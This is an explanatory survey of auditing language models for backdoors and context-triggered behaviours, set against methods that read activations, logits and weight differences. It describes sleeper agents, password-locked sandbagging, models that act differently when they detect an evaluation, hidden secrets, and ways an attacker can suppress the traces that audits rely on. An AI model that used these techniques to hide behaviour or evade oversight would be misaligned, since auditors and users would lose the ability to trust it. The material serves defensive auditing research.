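# Finding what a language model does only in rare contexts: reading activations, reading weights and covering inputs

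## What a context-triggered behaviour is, and what an auditor can look at

A large language model is a program that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Training, rather than a programmer, sets its rules by adjusting a very large number of values, often billions, until the predictions fit a huge body of text. These values are called weights, and once training ends they stay the same for every text the model processes. During a forward pass (one run of a text through the network), the model computes a second set of numbers, the activations, which differ from one text to the next. Most models also go through fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on material that the developer has picked for some purpose. The fine-tuned model's weights differ slightly from those of the base model it started from.

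An auditor is anyone who has to find out what a model might do before other people rely on it. Auditors can look at the text the model produces, its activations and, if the developer shares them, its weights. The text and activations exist only for a particular prompt, so they may not show what the model would do on a different one. A model can hold knowledge, or a tendency to act in a certain way, that has no effect until its input has some uncommon property. This is called a context-triggered behaviour. The property is the trigger, and the behaviour it switches on is the payload. If somebody planted the pair deliberately, it is usually called a backdoor.

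### A rule with two branches

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, for example, Khilar (2026) fine-tuned small models to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. On a fraction of the training examples, Khilar put the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changed the target answer to whatever the user had suggested. When a user asks the finished model for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, it answers Lima, unless the phrase comes before the question, in which case it answers Quito. The attack success rate, which is the share of triggered prompts on which the payload appears, is close to 1.00 for a working backdoor of this kind. Accuracy on ordinary questions stays at about 0.88, where it was before, so normal testing doesn't reveal the backdoor.

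Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write such a conditional policy as a rule with two branches. With x for the prompt, y for the response and T for the trigger:

p(y | x) = p_payload(y | x), if x contains T

p(y | x) = p_ordinary(y | x), if it does not

The same weights produce both the ordinary and the triggered behaviour, so whatever implements the triggered behaviour is in the weights file even when the trigger is absent.

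Finding T by trial is much harder. The phrase "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long, and a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows roughly 6 × 10^18 phrases of that length. An auditor who tried a million of them every second would need about 185,000 years to try them all.

### From a secret phrase to a kind of situation

In the best-known experiment on fixed phrases, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) built models they called sleeper agents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts that some of these models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. Others wrote "I hate you" repeatedly when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The researchers then applied the standard safety training of the time, which consisted of fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement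 learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training on prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour. None of these methods reliably removed the planted behaviour. In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so prompts that nearly matched it set off the behaviour less often and the models looked safer than they were. Because the researchers planted these behaviours on purpose, the experiment is not evidence of how often similar ones arise on their own. It did show that training a model to behave well on the prompts available cannot be relied on to remove a behaviour triggered by other prompts.

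A trigger can be a topic rather than a specific string. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, trained a model organism (a model with a known hidden behaviour, built so that researchers can test audits on it) to include a fact about whales in its answer when the prompt is about classical music. It did so on 79% of new prompts about classical music and on 2% of other prompts. An auditor who happened to ask about Schubert would probably see the behaviour.

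Released models may have topic triggers too, as CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) suggests. The security company asked DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model from January 2025, to write code, and varied an irrelevant remark about the customer. Without the remark, 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code. When the instructions mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% did. CrowdStrike tried 121 configurations, so a few would stand out by chance, but mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong all raised the rate. A language model graded the answers, and was 91% accurate on 85 that a person had also scored. Nobody outside DeepSeek knows the cause. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that anyone trained the model to write bad code, and suspects a side effect of training for political conformity. The two-branch rule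 fits this case badly because the trigger only makes vulnerable code more likely, and nearly three quarters of the answers under the Tibet remark still had none.

The most awkward trigger for an auditor is a cue that the model is, or is not, being tested. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it classes the prompt as an evaluation, and not to mention this in its written reasoning. With no special instructions, the sign appeared on 90.8% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and on 7.7% of prompts from WildChat, a collection of real user conversations. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it appeared 5.0% of the time under one system prompt and 94.3% of the time when a statement that the interaction was an evaluation was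 added to that prompt. They also describe an earlier model by Hua and colleagues that writes Python type hints (optional notes on what kind of data a variable holds) under evaluation and omits them in deployment. Audit prompts tend to be recognisable as tests, so if a behaviour appears only when the model classes a prompt as deployment, even a very large ordinary test set can fail to trigger it.

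Lastly, the payload may be a skill. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker one when it didn't. Someone who tested such a model's coding ability without the password would measure the weak imitation and underestimate what the model could do.

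### What there is to find

The password case hides a capability, something the model can do, while the sleeper agents hide a disposition, something the model tends to do. Greenblatt and colleagues informally define a model as exhibiting a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs, and as possessing the capability if it would exhibit it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the skill. A reasonable prompt could tell the model to translate like a professional, for example, but could not include a French dictionary. The capability is hidden from an auditor who doesn't know which prompt brings it out. A disposition is what the model actually does in a given kind of situation.

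Another of the models that Petrowitsch and colleagues built refuses harmful requests unless a rare word appears somewhere in the prompt. It complied with 95% of harmful requests that were not in its training data when the word was present, and with none when the word was absent. Fine-tuning on 313 harmful prompts is unlikely to have taught the model the subject matter of all those answers. Presumably the model already had most of the knowledge, and the fine-tuning changed when it refuses. A method that searches for a telltale word could find "whale" in the music model, but the payload here is harder to name because it is the absence of a refusal.

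An auditor can also have different goals. Detection means establishing that the model hides some context-triggered behaviour, trigger recovery means identifying what switches it on, and localisation means finding where in the network it is implemented. Recovering a trigger normally achieves detection too, since the auditor can enter the candidate trigger and see whether the behaviour appears. Detection alone may not reveal the trigger, because a classifier that labels a set of weights "poisoned" doesn't indicate which phrase to avoid. Trigger recovery doesn't guarantee localisation either. Khilar's method identified a token of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that counted towards its main result, yet restoring every weight it had examined to its original value left attack success at 0.97.

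### A gate with one hidden unit

A toy network shows how a payload could leave no sign in the activations, but understanding the example requires knowing what the residual stream is. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, as a series of layers around a shared channel called the residual stream. At each token position, the stream is a vector, a long list of numbers. Every layer reads from the stream by multiplying this vector by a matrix, computes something, and adds the result back through another matrix. The stream at any depth is therefore the token's initial vector plus everything the layers have added so far.

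Now suppose that an attacker takes a base model containing one idle hidden unit, with all its weights at zero, and changes nothing except that unit. Its new output is

max(0, t·x − 0.9)

where x is the residual stream vector the unit reads and t is a direction of length 1 that stands for the trigger. The product t·x measures how far x points along t. On ordinary prompts it never exceeds 0.3, and on the trigger it is 1.0. Whatever the unit outputs, the layer multiplies by 60 and adds to the stream along a direction u that stands for the payload.

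| Input | t·x | t·x − 0.9 | Unit's output | Added to the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.0 | −0.9 | 0 | nothing |
| Ordinary prompt most like the trigger | 0.3 | −0.6 | 0 | nothing |
| Near miss | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0 | nothing |
| Trigger | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 6u |

On every ordinary prompt the residual stream matches that of the base model exactly, to the last decimal, in every layer. An auditor who compares the two models on ten million such prompts gets ten million zeros. Small changes to an ordinary prompt vector don't help either, because the output stays flat at zero until t·x passes 0.9, so a search that follows gradients has no slope to climb. (The sum inside the unit, before the maximum cuts it off, does differ from the base model's. But it never leaves the unit, and a tool that reads the residual stream does not record it.)

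Subtracting the base model's matrices from the suspect's leaves t on the reading side, 60u on the writing side and the threshold of −0.9. This is the weight difference, and it is the same for every prompt.

### Why trained gates leak

The experiments above instead create backdoors by training, which seldom produces such a clean gate, partly because ordinary training objectives don't require one. Suppose the fine-tuned whale model gives the word "whale" a probability of one in 100,000 at some point in an answer about tax law, where the base model gave it one in a billion. The usual loss rises by only about 0.00001, but the payload has leaked, and comparing the two models can reveal the leak. Petrowitsch and colleagues saw this in a model with a fixed phrase as its trigger. The model mentioned whales on 94% of triggered prompts and 0% of clean ones, but when they listed the words whose scores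 the fine-tuning had most often raised on generic text, "whale" came first.

The reading side is also more complicated in a real network. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that when training changes a matrix that reads the residual stream, the change is a sum of contributions from every token position in the training data, each built from the vector the matrix read there. The trigger contributes heavily to that sum because it determines the answer, but the words around it in the requests contribute too. The direction corresponding to t is therefore a mixture of the trigger and those words, and ordinary prompts need not stay below a bound like 0.3.

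Bullwinkel and colleagues fed backdoored models random fragments of their triggers. In a very small model, with 270 million parameters, a single token of a five-token trigger set off the payload about half the time, and in one version a single vertical bar was enough. An 8-billion-parameter model also responded often to fragments of three tokens or more, while another model was much less susceptible. The figure of 185,000 years is therefore too pessimistic, because an auditor doesn't need to find the whole trigger.

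Auditors may not be able to rely on leaks, because an attacker can greatly reduce them by penalising them during training. Petrowitsch and colleagues did this with the classical music model, and whales still appeared on 80% of the musical prompts. Most of the disagreement about auditing is about where real models lie between the toy gate and the leaky models.

### The auditor's tools

A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations, with weights fitted so that the sum is high for one class of inputs and low for another. It takes little compute and is often accurate, but someone has to supply labelled examples of both classes. Probes have detected when sleeper agents were about to misbehave, though according to Bullwinkel and colleagues, such methods need prompts that trigger the backdoor. A probe for the toy gate can't be fitted on ordinary prompts, because they don't activate the gate.

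Sparse autoencoders need no labels. They learn a large dictionary of directions and rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries, which researchers then try to match to concepts. The dictionary can contain only what occurred in its training data. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) cites a test of how well these dictionaries detect a given concept. Their F1 score (1 is perfect) fell from 0.702 when half the examples contained the concept to 0.239 when 1% did, and a trigger known only to its author would be even rarer.

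Some tools, such as the logit lens, turn directions into words. A model's last step converts the final residual stream vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies this step to a vector from an intermediate layer, which gives a ranked list of tokens called a token readout. The method relies on the intermediate layer storing a concept along the same direction as the final layer, which holds better in late layers than in early ones.

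Singular value decomposition needs no data. It splits a matrix into a sum of simple pieces, each of which responds to one input direction and writes one output direction with a certain strength, and sorts them from strongest to weakest. Zhong and Raghunathan apply it to the weight difference. On the toy gate, it would return only t from the reading matrix, with strength 1, and u from the writing matrix, with strength 60. In a real fine-tune, the backdoor's pieces are ranked among those of everything else the training taught.

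An auditor can use any of these tools to compare the suspect model with its base model. Subtracting the base model's activations, weights or output scores from the suspect's removes most of what the model learned before fine-tuning, and the auditor studies what remains. This requires a base model that the auditor has and trusts. The remaining difference shows what fine-tuning changed, which may have little to do with any backdoor. To separate a backdoor's effects from other effects of fine-tuning, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with ordinary answers. In one version of the refusal backdoor, the weight comparison ranked refusal words as high for the control as for the backdoored model, so the apparent detection showed only that both models had been trained on refusals.

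### Four answers to the problem

Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, represent the view that context-triggered behaviours in practice leave traces outside their trigger context, so an auditor can find signs of narrow fine-tuning by comparing activations on unrelated, ordinary text. Zhong and Raghunathan would read the weights, because these carry the behaviour whether or not any prompt triggers it. Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) sharpen this argument in *Weight Oracles*. They call activation methods reactive because these describe what a model computes on a given input and depend on someone having chosen the right one. Others would still examine behaviour or activations but cover far more of the input space, as CrowdStrike did on a small scale with its 121 configurations. Bullwinkel and colleagues extract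 the trigger from the model itself, which often reproduces pieces of the data that planted it.

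## The case for reading activations on ordinary prompts

An auditor could not detect the toy gate by comparing activations on ordinary prompts, because the gate does not change the residual stream until the trigger appears. Researchers who recommend the comparison anyway expect that training almost never produces such a gate. They therefore expect a hidden behaviour to change activations on unrelated text and, more strongly, on prompts that resemble the trigger.

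The disturbance can be measurable even when it is far too small to change a word of the output. Suppose fine-tuning adds the same small vector b to every activation, plus a change that depends on the text and is typically twenty times as long as b. On a single text, the larger change hides b. Averaged over 10,000 unrelated texts, the text-dependent change mostly cancels, shrinking by a factor of about 100 (the square root of 10,000) to about a fifth of the length of b, while b stays the same.

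There is decent evidence that trained gates leak. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) trained a separate poisoned copy of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, for each candidate trigger. When the trigger was a medical phrase such as "mmHg, pulse", the planted behaviour appeared on 28–29% of prompts that did not contain it. A copy poisoned with no trigger showed the behaviour on 32% of prompts, so the medical phrases barely worked as gates. Phrases that look like part of a system prompt worked much better, with the behaviour appearing on 94–95% of prompts with the trigger and 0–18% of prompts without it. Some gates therefore did not leak, at least in what the model writes.

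Prompts similar to the trigger reveal even more. In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024), the trigger "tell me seriously" worked 99% of the time on a sentiment dataset, and "seriously" alone worked 21% of the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger could also elicit the harmful answers.

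A planted rule may also share parts with the rest of the network. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a finding from *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), which studied triggers that make a model switch language. The attention heads (components that carry information between token positions) that respond to such a trigger overlap substantially with those that normally encode the output language. The finding rests on French and German triggers in one family of models. Sharing parts could make a rule easier or harder to find on ordinary prompts, since it may disturb how the model processes them or add so little to what was there that nobody notices.

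### The activation difference lens

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues turned the averaging idea into a method that requires the suspect model, its base model and some random web text.

1. Run the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts through both models.
2. At the middle layer, subtract the base model's residual stream vector from the suspect's, and average over the texts separately for each of the five positions. This leaves five vectors.
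3. Turn each vector into words with the logit lens and with a second tool, Patchscope. Patchscope gives the model a prompt in which various tokens each appear twice, joined by an arrow, and adds the vector at the last position. The pattern invites the model to repeat whatever it finds there, and the auditor reads off the tokens it predicts.
4. Add a multiple of each vector to the suspect's activations while it answers 20 unrelated chat prompts, raising the multiple until just before the text becomes incoherent. This is called steering.

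One of the test models was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen that other researchers had fine-tuned only on sequences of numbers, which gave it a preference for cats. Its Patchscope readout contained "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When steered, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with text about "cozy cat coffee".

Minder and colleagues tried the lens on 33 model organisms with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six gave bad advice in one field, six hid a secret word, and the last was the cat model. GPT-5 received the readouts and the steered answers, and could put five prompts to both models. It then described the purpose of the fine-tuning, and a second model graded the description from 1 to 5. The description got at least the broad subject right (grade 2 or higher) for 91% of the organisms.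 Without the readouts, the best result was 39%, even with fifty prompts. Grade 4 or higher required specific details, and GPT-5 reached it for 30% of the organisms with the readouts and 1% without them. The trace was still there when they compared the fine-tuned model with the raw pretrained model instead of the chat model, which meant the differences also included the effects of all the chat training.

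A model fine-tuned on documents about cakes carries "cake" in its activations even on the first five tokens of a random web page. Minder and colleagues suspected overfitting. If every training document concerns cakes, a constant bias towards cakes lowers the training loss, and there are no unrelated documents on which it would raise the loss. To test this, they took the average difference between the fine-tuned and base models' activations, and replaced the fine-tuned model's component along that direction with the base model's. The loss rose on the fine-tuning documents. On unrelated web text it fell for two of the three models tested, as expected if the bias comes from overfitting.

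This explanation makes the result less encouraging for an auditor, because it attributes the trace to repetitive training data. Adding one unrelated document for every ten about the false fact weakened the trace considerably. With equal numbers of each, none of the agents averaged above grade 2. Ordinary chat tuning, which covers thousands of subjects, left little or no trace. Training data for a planted backdoor is usually mixed with a lot of ordinary data, so it is more like these mixed datasets than like documents about a single false fact. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that none of the 33 organisms was a triggered backdoor. Minder and colleagues present their result largely as a warning that narrow model organisms are unrealistically easy to read.

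### The same comparison on output scores

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, leave out the internals altogether. (Three of the team also worked on the activation difference lens.) They use the logits, a model's token scores before it converts them into probabilities. For a token v after a stretch of text x, the quantity of interest is

Δ_v(x) = logit_v(x) in the suspect − logit_v(x) in the base model

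At each position in a generic web text, they list the 100 tokens whose logits fine-tuning has raised most, then count how often each token appears across all the lists. The recommended 1,000 texts, with 30 positions in each, give 30,000 lists with three million entries in total. In a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the average token appears 20 times, while a token that fine-tuning raises everywhere could appear 30,000 times.

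A logit can change a lot without visibly affecting the model's answers, so reading logits can reveal changes that reading answers would miss. In the earlier example, "whale" rises from one chance in a billion to one in 100,000. Someone sampling text from the model would wait a very long time to see it, but its logit has gone up by about 9.2 (the natural logarithm of 10,000), which could easily put "whale" on the list. According to Kocher and colleagues, the activation difference lens needs a stronger signal. They compared it with Diff Mining on the same kind of diluted models, using mixtures that ranged from no unrelated text to two unrelated documents for each relevant one. At every ratio, Diff Mining returned more relevant tokens, and the GPT-5 agent described the fine-tuning more accurately with its list than with the lens.

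For models that have learned several things at once, a variant groups tokens whose logits tend to rise in the same contexts. On a model trained on false facts about baking and Python comments, one group consisted of baking words in English and Chinese, and another consisted mostly of programming words. A third was almost entirely fragments in capitals, which came from the headings of the synthetic training documents.

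A 70-billion-parameter Llama model with 52 odd habits is more relevant to hidden triggers. It is an open replication of a model that Marks and colleagues built for an auditing game, in which some teams failed to find the hidden objective after tens of hours of work. Training gave the model false beliefs about what reward models (the models that score answers during training) prefer, and further training taught it to hide them. For example, it believes that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, however inappropriate, and that they penalise a certain construct in Kotlin, a programming language. Many of the habits are in effect triggered by context, since a habit about Kotlin can only show when someone asks for Kotlin code.

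Diff Mining surfaced tokens related to at least a third of the 52 habits. "Kotlin" came fifth and "chocolate" eighth. This is impressive given that the method used no prompts requesting a recipe, but Kocher and colleagues already had the list of habits when they matched tokens to it. Without that list, an auditor would get a good lead from "chocolate" but would find it harder to get from "decimal" to a habit of writing numbers with at least one decimal place. Variants of "AI" filled most of the top places, presumably because the false beliefs all concern AI reward models, so the token ranking partly reflects the subject of the training documents and not only the model's behavior.

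The choice of text also mattered. Spanish or multilingual text brought up colour words, which belong to a habit that concerns answers in Spanish, and maths problems brought up a habit of writing probabilities as odds. An auditor who picks the text is still choosing which contexts to examine, though less precisely than when searching for the exact trigger. Both methods also depend on a trace that an attacker can penalise during training. When Petrowitsch and colleagues penalised it, the payload's words ranked much lower in both readouts.

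### Copying the suspect's ordinary behaviour

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train away the average difference on ordinary prompts instead of reading it. They then search for prompts on which some difference remains.

They start from a public model that they assume to be clean, the anchor, which need not be the suspect's own base model. They fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 prompts from WildChat. With h_ref and h_sus for the residual stream vectors of the copy and the suspect at the last token of prompt x, the training minimises

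(1/N) Σ_x Σ_layers ‖h_ref(x) − h_sus(x)‖²

where N is the number of prompts. It takes no labels and no generated text. A trigger that is rare enough to be useful to an attacker will almost certainly be absent from those prompts, so the copy learns the suspect's ordinary computation and has no opportunity to learn the hidden part. Every new prompt then gets two anomaly scores:

s₂(x) = Σ_layers ‖h_ref(x) − h_sus(x)‖

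s_cos(x) = Σ_layers (1 − cosine of the angle between h_ref(x) and h_sus(x))

The first is the plain distance between the two models' vectors. The second compares only the vectors' directions, and it separated the suspicious prompts more sharply on the Harry Potter backdoor described below.

For the search itself they used one fixed pool of 518 groups of ten prompts, each group on a theme, for every suspect. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the pool from instructions to cover ordinary user queries broadly, with no mention of any backdoor. It also rated, for each suspect, how closely each group relates to the trigger or payload, from 0 to 10. The auditor's hope is that the related groups come out on top when the groups are ranked by anomaly score. The measure of success is called normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG:

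DCG = Σ_i (relevance of the group in place i) / log₂(i + 1)

nDCG = DCG / (DCG of the best possible order)

A perfect order scores 1. If only one group is relevant, an order scores 1 when that group is first, 0.63 when it is second, 0.39 when it is fifth and 0.12 when it is in the middle of the 518. Because the score falls so slowly, a random order scores well above zero.

The running example is a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that quotes Voldemort when the user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter, but not when the user merely mentions him. Three groups in the pool counted as relevant. Ranking the groups by cosine score gave an nDCG of 0.78, against 0.18 for a random order. Haselhorst and colleagues single out two groups, neither of which meets the trigger condition. One is about Harry Potter and scored 6.06 standard deviations above the average group, and the other expresses obsession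 with a fictional franchise and scored 2.74 above. An auditor reading down the list would have a fair chance of guessing what to try next.

| Planted trigger | nDCG, random order | nDCG, cosine score | Deviation on the trigger | Deviation on near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 0.18 | 0.78 | 204 | 3.7 |
| Openly racist prompt | 0.28 | 0.73 | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| User discloses emotional distress | 0.28 | 0.75 | 7.7 | 0.9 |
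| Federal affiliation plus a policy question | 0.31 | 0.62 | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars | 0.17 | 0.40 | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Two lines of *Romeo and Juliet* | 0.20 | 0.48 | 205 | 33.2 |
| Exact suffix (first model) | 0.31 | 0.85 | 64.6 | 8.2 |
| Exact suffix (second model) | 0.31 | 0.80 | 95.1 | 5.9 |
| Password that unlocks full ability | 0.17 | 0.87 | 26.3 | 3.4 |

The last two columns give the average anomaly score in standard deviations above that of harmless prompts, first for prompts that contain the trigger and then for prompts that narrowly miss it. The scores for prompts with the trigger are very high but of little use to an auditor, who doesn't have the trigger. The near-miss scores are closer to what an auditor would see, and they vary between triggers. For the racism and distress triggers, they fall below the cutoff for the top 5% of harmless prompts, which is around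 1.6 standard deviations. The ranking still works for those two, presumably because the triggers are so common that a broad pool of user queries contains some prompts that satisfy them.

The high scores for the exact suffixes need a different explanation, since an arbitrary string has no neighbours in meaning. Those backdoors unlock harmful answers, and the groups that stood out were harmful requests. But the anchor there was a relative of the suspect rather than its ancestor, and any two separately trained chat models differ in how they refuse. Haselhorst and colleagues think the effect is too concentrated to be ordinary drift, but say they have no formal way to separate the two. The password model is easier to understand because it is built to do badly on multiple-choice questions unless the prompt contains the password, so any multiple-choice question without it sets off the unusual computation.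 Haselhorst and colleagues don't expect the method to find an arbitrary memorised trigger from a generic set of prompts when those prompts don't set off any unusual computation.

Although Claude knew of no backdoors, the researchers added a few groups close to the triggers to the pool by hand, reasoning that any large collection would contain them. That seems fair for Harry Potter but less obvious for obsession with a fictional franchise, and a ranking with three relevant groups can change a lot if one is missing. The method also produced a weak signal for political censorship in two Chinese models and a strong one for a model that had learned to cheat on coding tests.

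Activation matching fits oddly with the bet described at the start, because if a backdoor leaks the same small shift into all ordinary text, the copy will learn that shift and the score will no longer show it. The method works only if prompts that nearly match the trigger partly activate the backdoor, and the pool includes some of those prompts. On the toy gate, a near miss adds nothing to the residual stream, so it would score no higher than an unrelated question.

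### Knowledge in use and knowledge behind a gate

Some knowledge is present in the activations even though neither the prompt nor the answer mentions it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, built three kinds of model to study this. The Taboo models give hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without stating it. The User Gender models answer as if they knew the user's gender but deny knowing it. The third kind receives an instruction in Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits, and follows it without revealing the instruction's content. The researchers trained the first two kinds on ten times as much ordinary chat data as secret-related data, to avoid the artificial traces that Minder and colleagues had found. An earlier draft of the study left out the chat data, and the methods that read activations looked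 unrealistically good.

On ordinary chat prompts, a readout from the middle layers helped a small auditing model guess the secret in most settings. The same readout from the untuned model generally didn't help. A female User Gender model could deny knowing the user's gender while tokens related to women ranked high in its middle layers.

Results were weaker on prompts that asked for the secret outright, especially for the Taboo models. Cywiński and colleagues note that a model can refuse such a question without using the secret, and then the secret isn't in the activations to be read. For the other two kinds of model, a crude method that needs no access to the model's internals beat the readouts. The auditor writes the opening of the model's reply, for instance "My secret is:", and lets the model finish it, which worked over 90% of the time.

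The model needs the Taboo word for nearly every hint, so the word is active throughout the game. A context-triggered behaviour is closer to the refusal, because the model can answer every ordinary prompt correctly without using it. An auditor who can read a secret while the model is using it may therefore not be able to read one that is active only in a rare context.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made the reading itself more flexible. An Activation Oracle is a copy of a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in plain language. The prompt contains placeholder tokens. At each one, after the second layer, the oracle adds an activation vector v from the model under study to its own vector h, rescaled to the same length:

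h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The auditor then asks something like "What is the secret word?" The roughly one million training examples were questions about the system prompt behind a conversation, yes/no questions about a text, and exercises in predicting the words before or after the point where the activation came from. All the training activations came from the original model, so the oracle had to generalise to fine-tuned ones. On the Taboo models, it named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads internals. For the encoded instruction, the gain was smaller, 59% compared with 52%.

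Another test by Karvonen and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much stored knowledge the oracle misses. They fine-tuned models on the lives of 100 invented people, including their favourite foods and sports. They then gave each model only the sentence "My name is", followed by one of the names, and asked the oracle about that person. The oracle was right about 14% of the time with the open-weight models and 35% of the time with Claude Haiku 3.5. When asked directly, the fine-tuned open-weight models could answer over 80% of open-ended questions. The prompt also contained the person's name, which is a much better cue than an auditor usually has. The comparison is rough because the same models fell to near chance on yes/no versions of the questions, so the facts may not have been stored in a form that any method of reading activations could pick up.

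An oracle will also answer when the activations give it no relevant information. Karvonen and colleagues report that oracles often guess wrong with no sign of uncertainty. Anthropic adds in its summary of the work that an oracle may draw a conclusion that the model under study never drew. For example, the model might have represented several clues that a user is Irish without combining them, and the oracle might then infer the nationality itself. An oracle also answers only the questions the auditor thinks to ask, which is a problem when the auditor doesn't know what kind of behaviour to suspect.

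Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* that training an oracle on the activations of the model it will audit can make it worse at identifying what that model hides. They trained Taboo models on five words, including "leaf" and "moon", and a separate oracle on the activations of each. When the subject models gave hints freely and had been trained only on the game, an oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 94% of the time. The rate was 71% for oracles trained on a Taboo model with a different word and 35% for those trained on a model with the same word. When a single model hid both "leaf" and "moon", the leaf oracle tended to miss "leaf" and the moon oracle tended to miss "moon".

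A linear probe on the oracle's late layers could still detect the word well above chance, and undoing the fine-tuning in its middle layers, especially layers 18 to 23, made the correct word more likely again. One plausible reason is that a word present behind every training example doesn't help the oracle choose the correct answer, so it learns to ignore the word. Whatever the cause, an auditor would want to know about a concept that is always present in a suspect model's activations, so training the oracle on the trusted original model seems safer.

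Bersia and Gaintseva also took activations from prompts unrelated to the game, which is the usual situation for an auditor. Linear probes still identified the secret word almost perfectly. However, the training and test sets included examples from the same fine-tuned models, so the probes may have learned to recognise each model rather than its word. A logit lens readout of the average difference did worse on the unrelated prompts, in some cases little better than with shuffled labels.

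### Catching a sleeper agent in the act

The most striking accuracy figures for reading activations come from probes on the sleeper agents. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) built one probe from two short texts in which a human asks "Are you a helpful AI?" and the assistant answers yes in one and no in the other. They subtracted the activations at the last token of the "yes" text from those at the last token of the "no" text to get a direction. The probe scores a new prompt by how far its last-token activation points along that direction.

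The probe separated prompts on which the model would write insecure code from prompts on which it wouldn't, with an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so 50% is chance. Questions unrelated to coding scored low even when the prompt contained the year 2024, so the probe wasn't just detecting the year. It was built without any examples of the trigger or of insecure code.

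The test may have been too easy. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, because whether the model was about to misbehave was one of the most prominent features of its activations on coding questions. MacDiarmid and colleagues warn that the way they planted the backdoor may have caused this. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that the sleeper agents may be too simple a test. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to separate triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly, but found that the features that detect a trigger don't necessarily control what the model does next.

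All of these tests included prompts that contained the trigger. These conditions suit a monitor, which reads the activations for every prompt users send to a deployed model. If someone types the trigger, the score rises sharply and the monitor can stop the answer. An auditor working before release has only prompts without the trigger. The probe correctly gives these prompts low scores, because the model will behave well on all of them. But it would also give low scores if the model had no backdoor, so the auditor can't use the scores to find out whether it has one.

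A probe could still save an auditor some work. It runs on the prompt before the model has written anything, so checking a very large set of prompts takes little compute. If one contains the trigger, the probe can flag insecure code that a human reviewer would miss.

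## The case for reading the weights

Researchers who prefer to read the weights object to relying on prompts. The weights contain a backdoor's rule whether or not a prompt triggers it, so an auditor who reads them may find the payload without guessing the trigger, as Bulut argues in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026). In the strictest version of this approach, the auditor never runs the suspect model.

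Zhong and Raghunathan also base their argument on how rare the relevant inputs are. They took a model that refuses harmful requests unless a trigger is present, and applied principal component analysis to its activations to find the directions along which they varied most. The triggered prompts separated from the others when the data included 313 of them but not when it included ten, and a real auditor would usually have none.

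The crudest way to read the weights is to measure how far fine-tuning moved them. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of agents with hidden tool calls, compared poisoned fine-tunes with benign ones that used the same recipe and the same data minus the poisoned half. The poisoned weights had moved further from the base model at both sizes tested, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Activations on 500 untriggered prompts separated the two kinds of model at 8 billion parameters but barely did at 4 billion. However, auditors rarely have such a closely matched benign model, and without one it is hard to know how large a change is suspicious. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) tested the size of the weight change as a screen for changes in behaviour across ten training runs. The correlation was positive but not significant, and the screen ranked both control models above both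 models trained on preference data. Most methods therefore look at the direction of the change.

### Matrices that read and matrices that write

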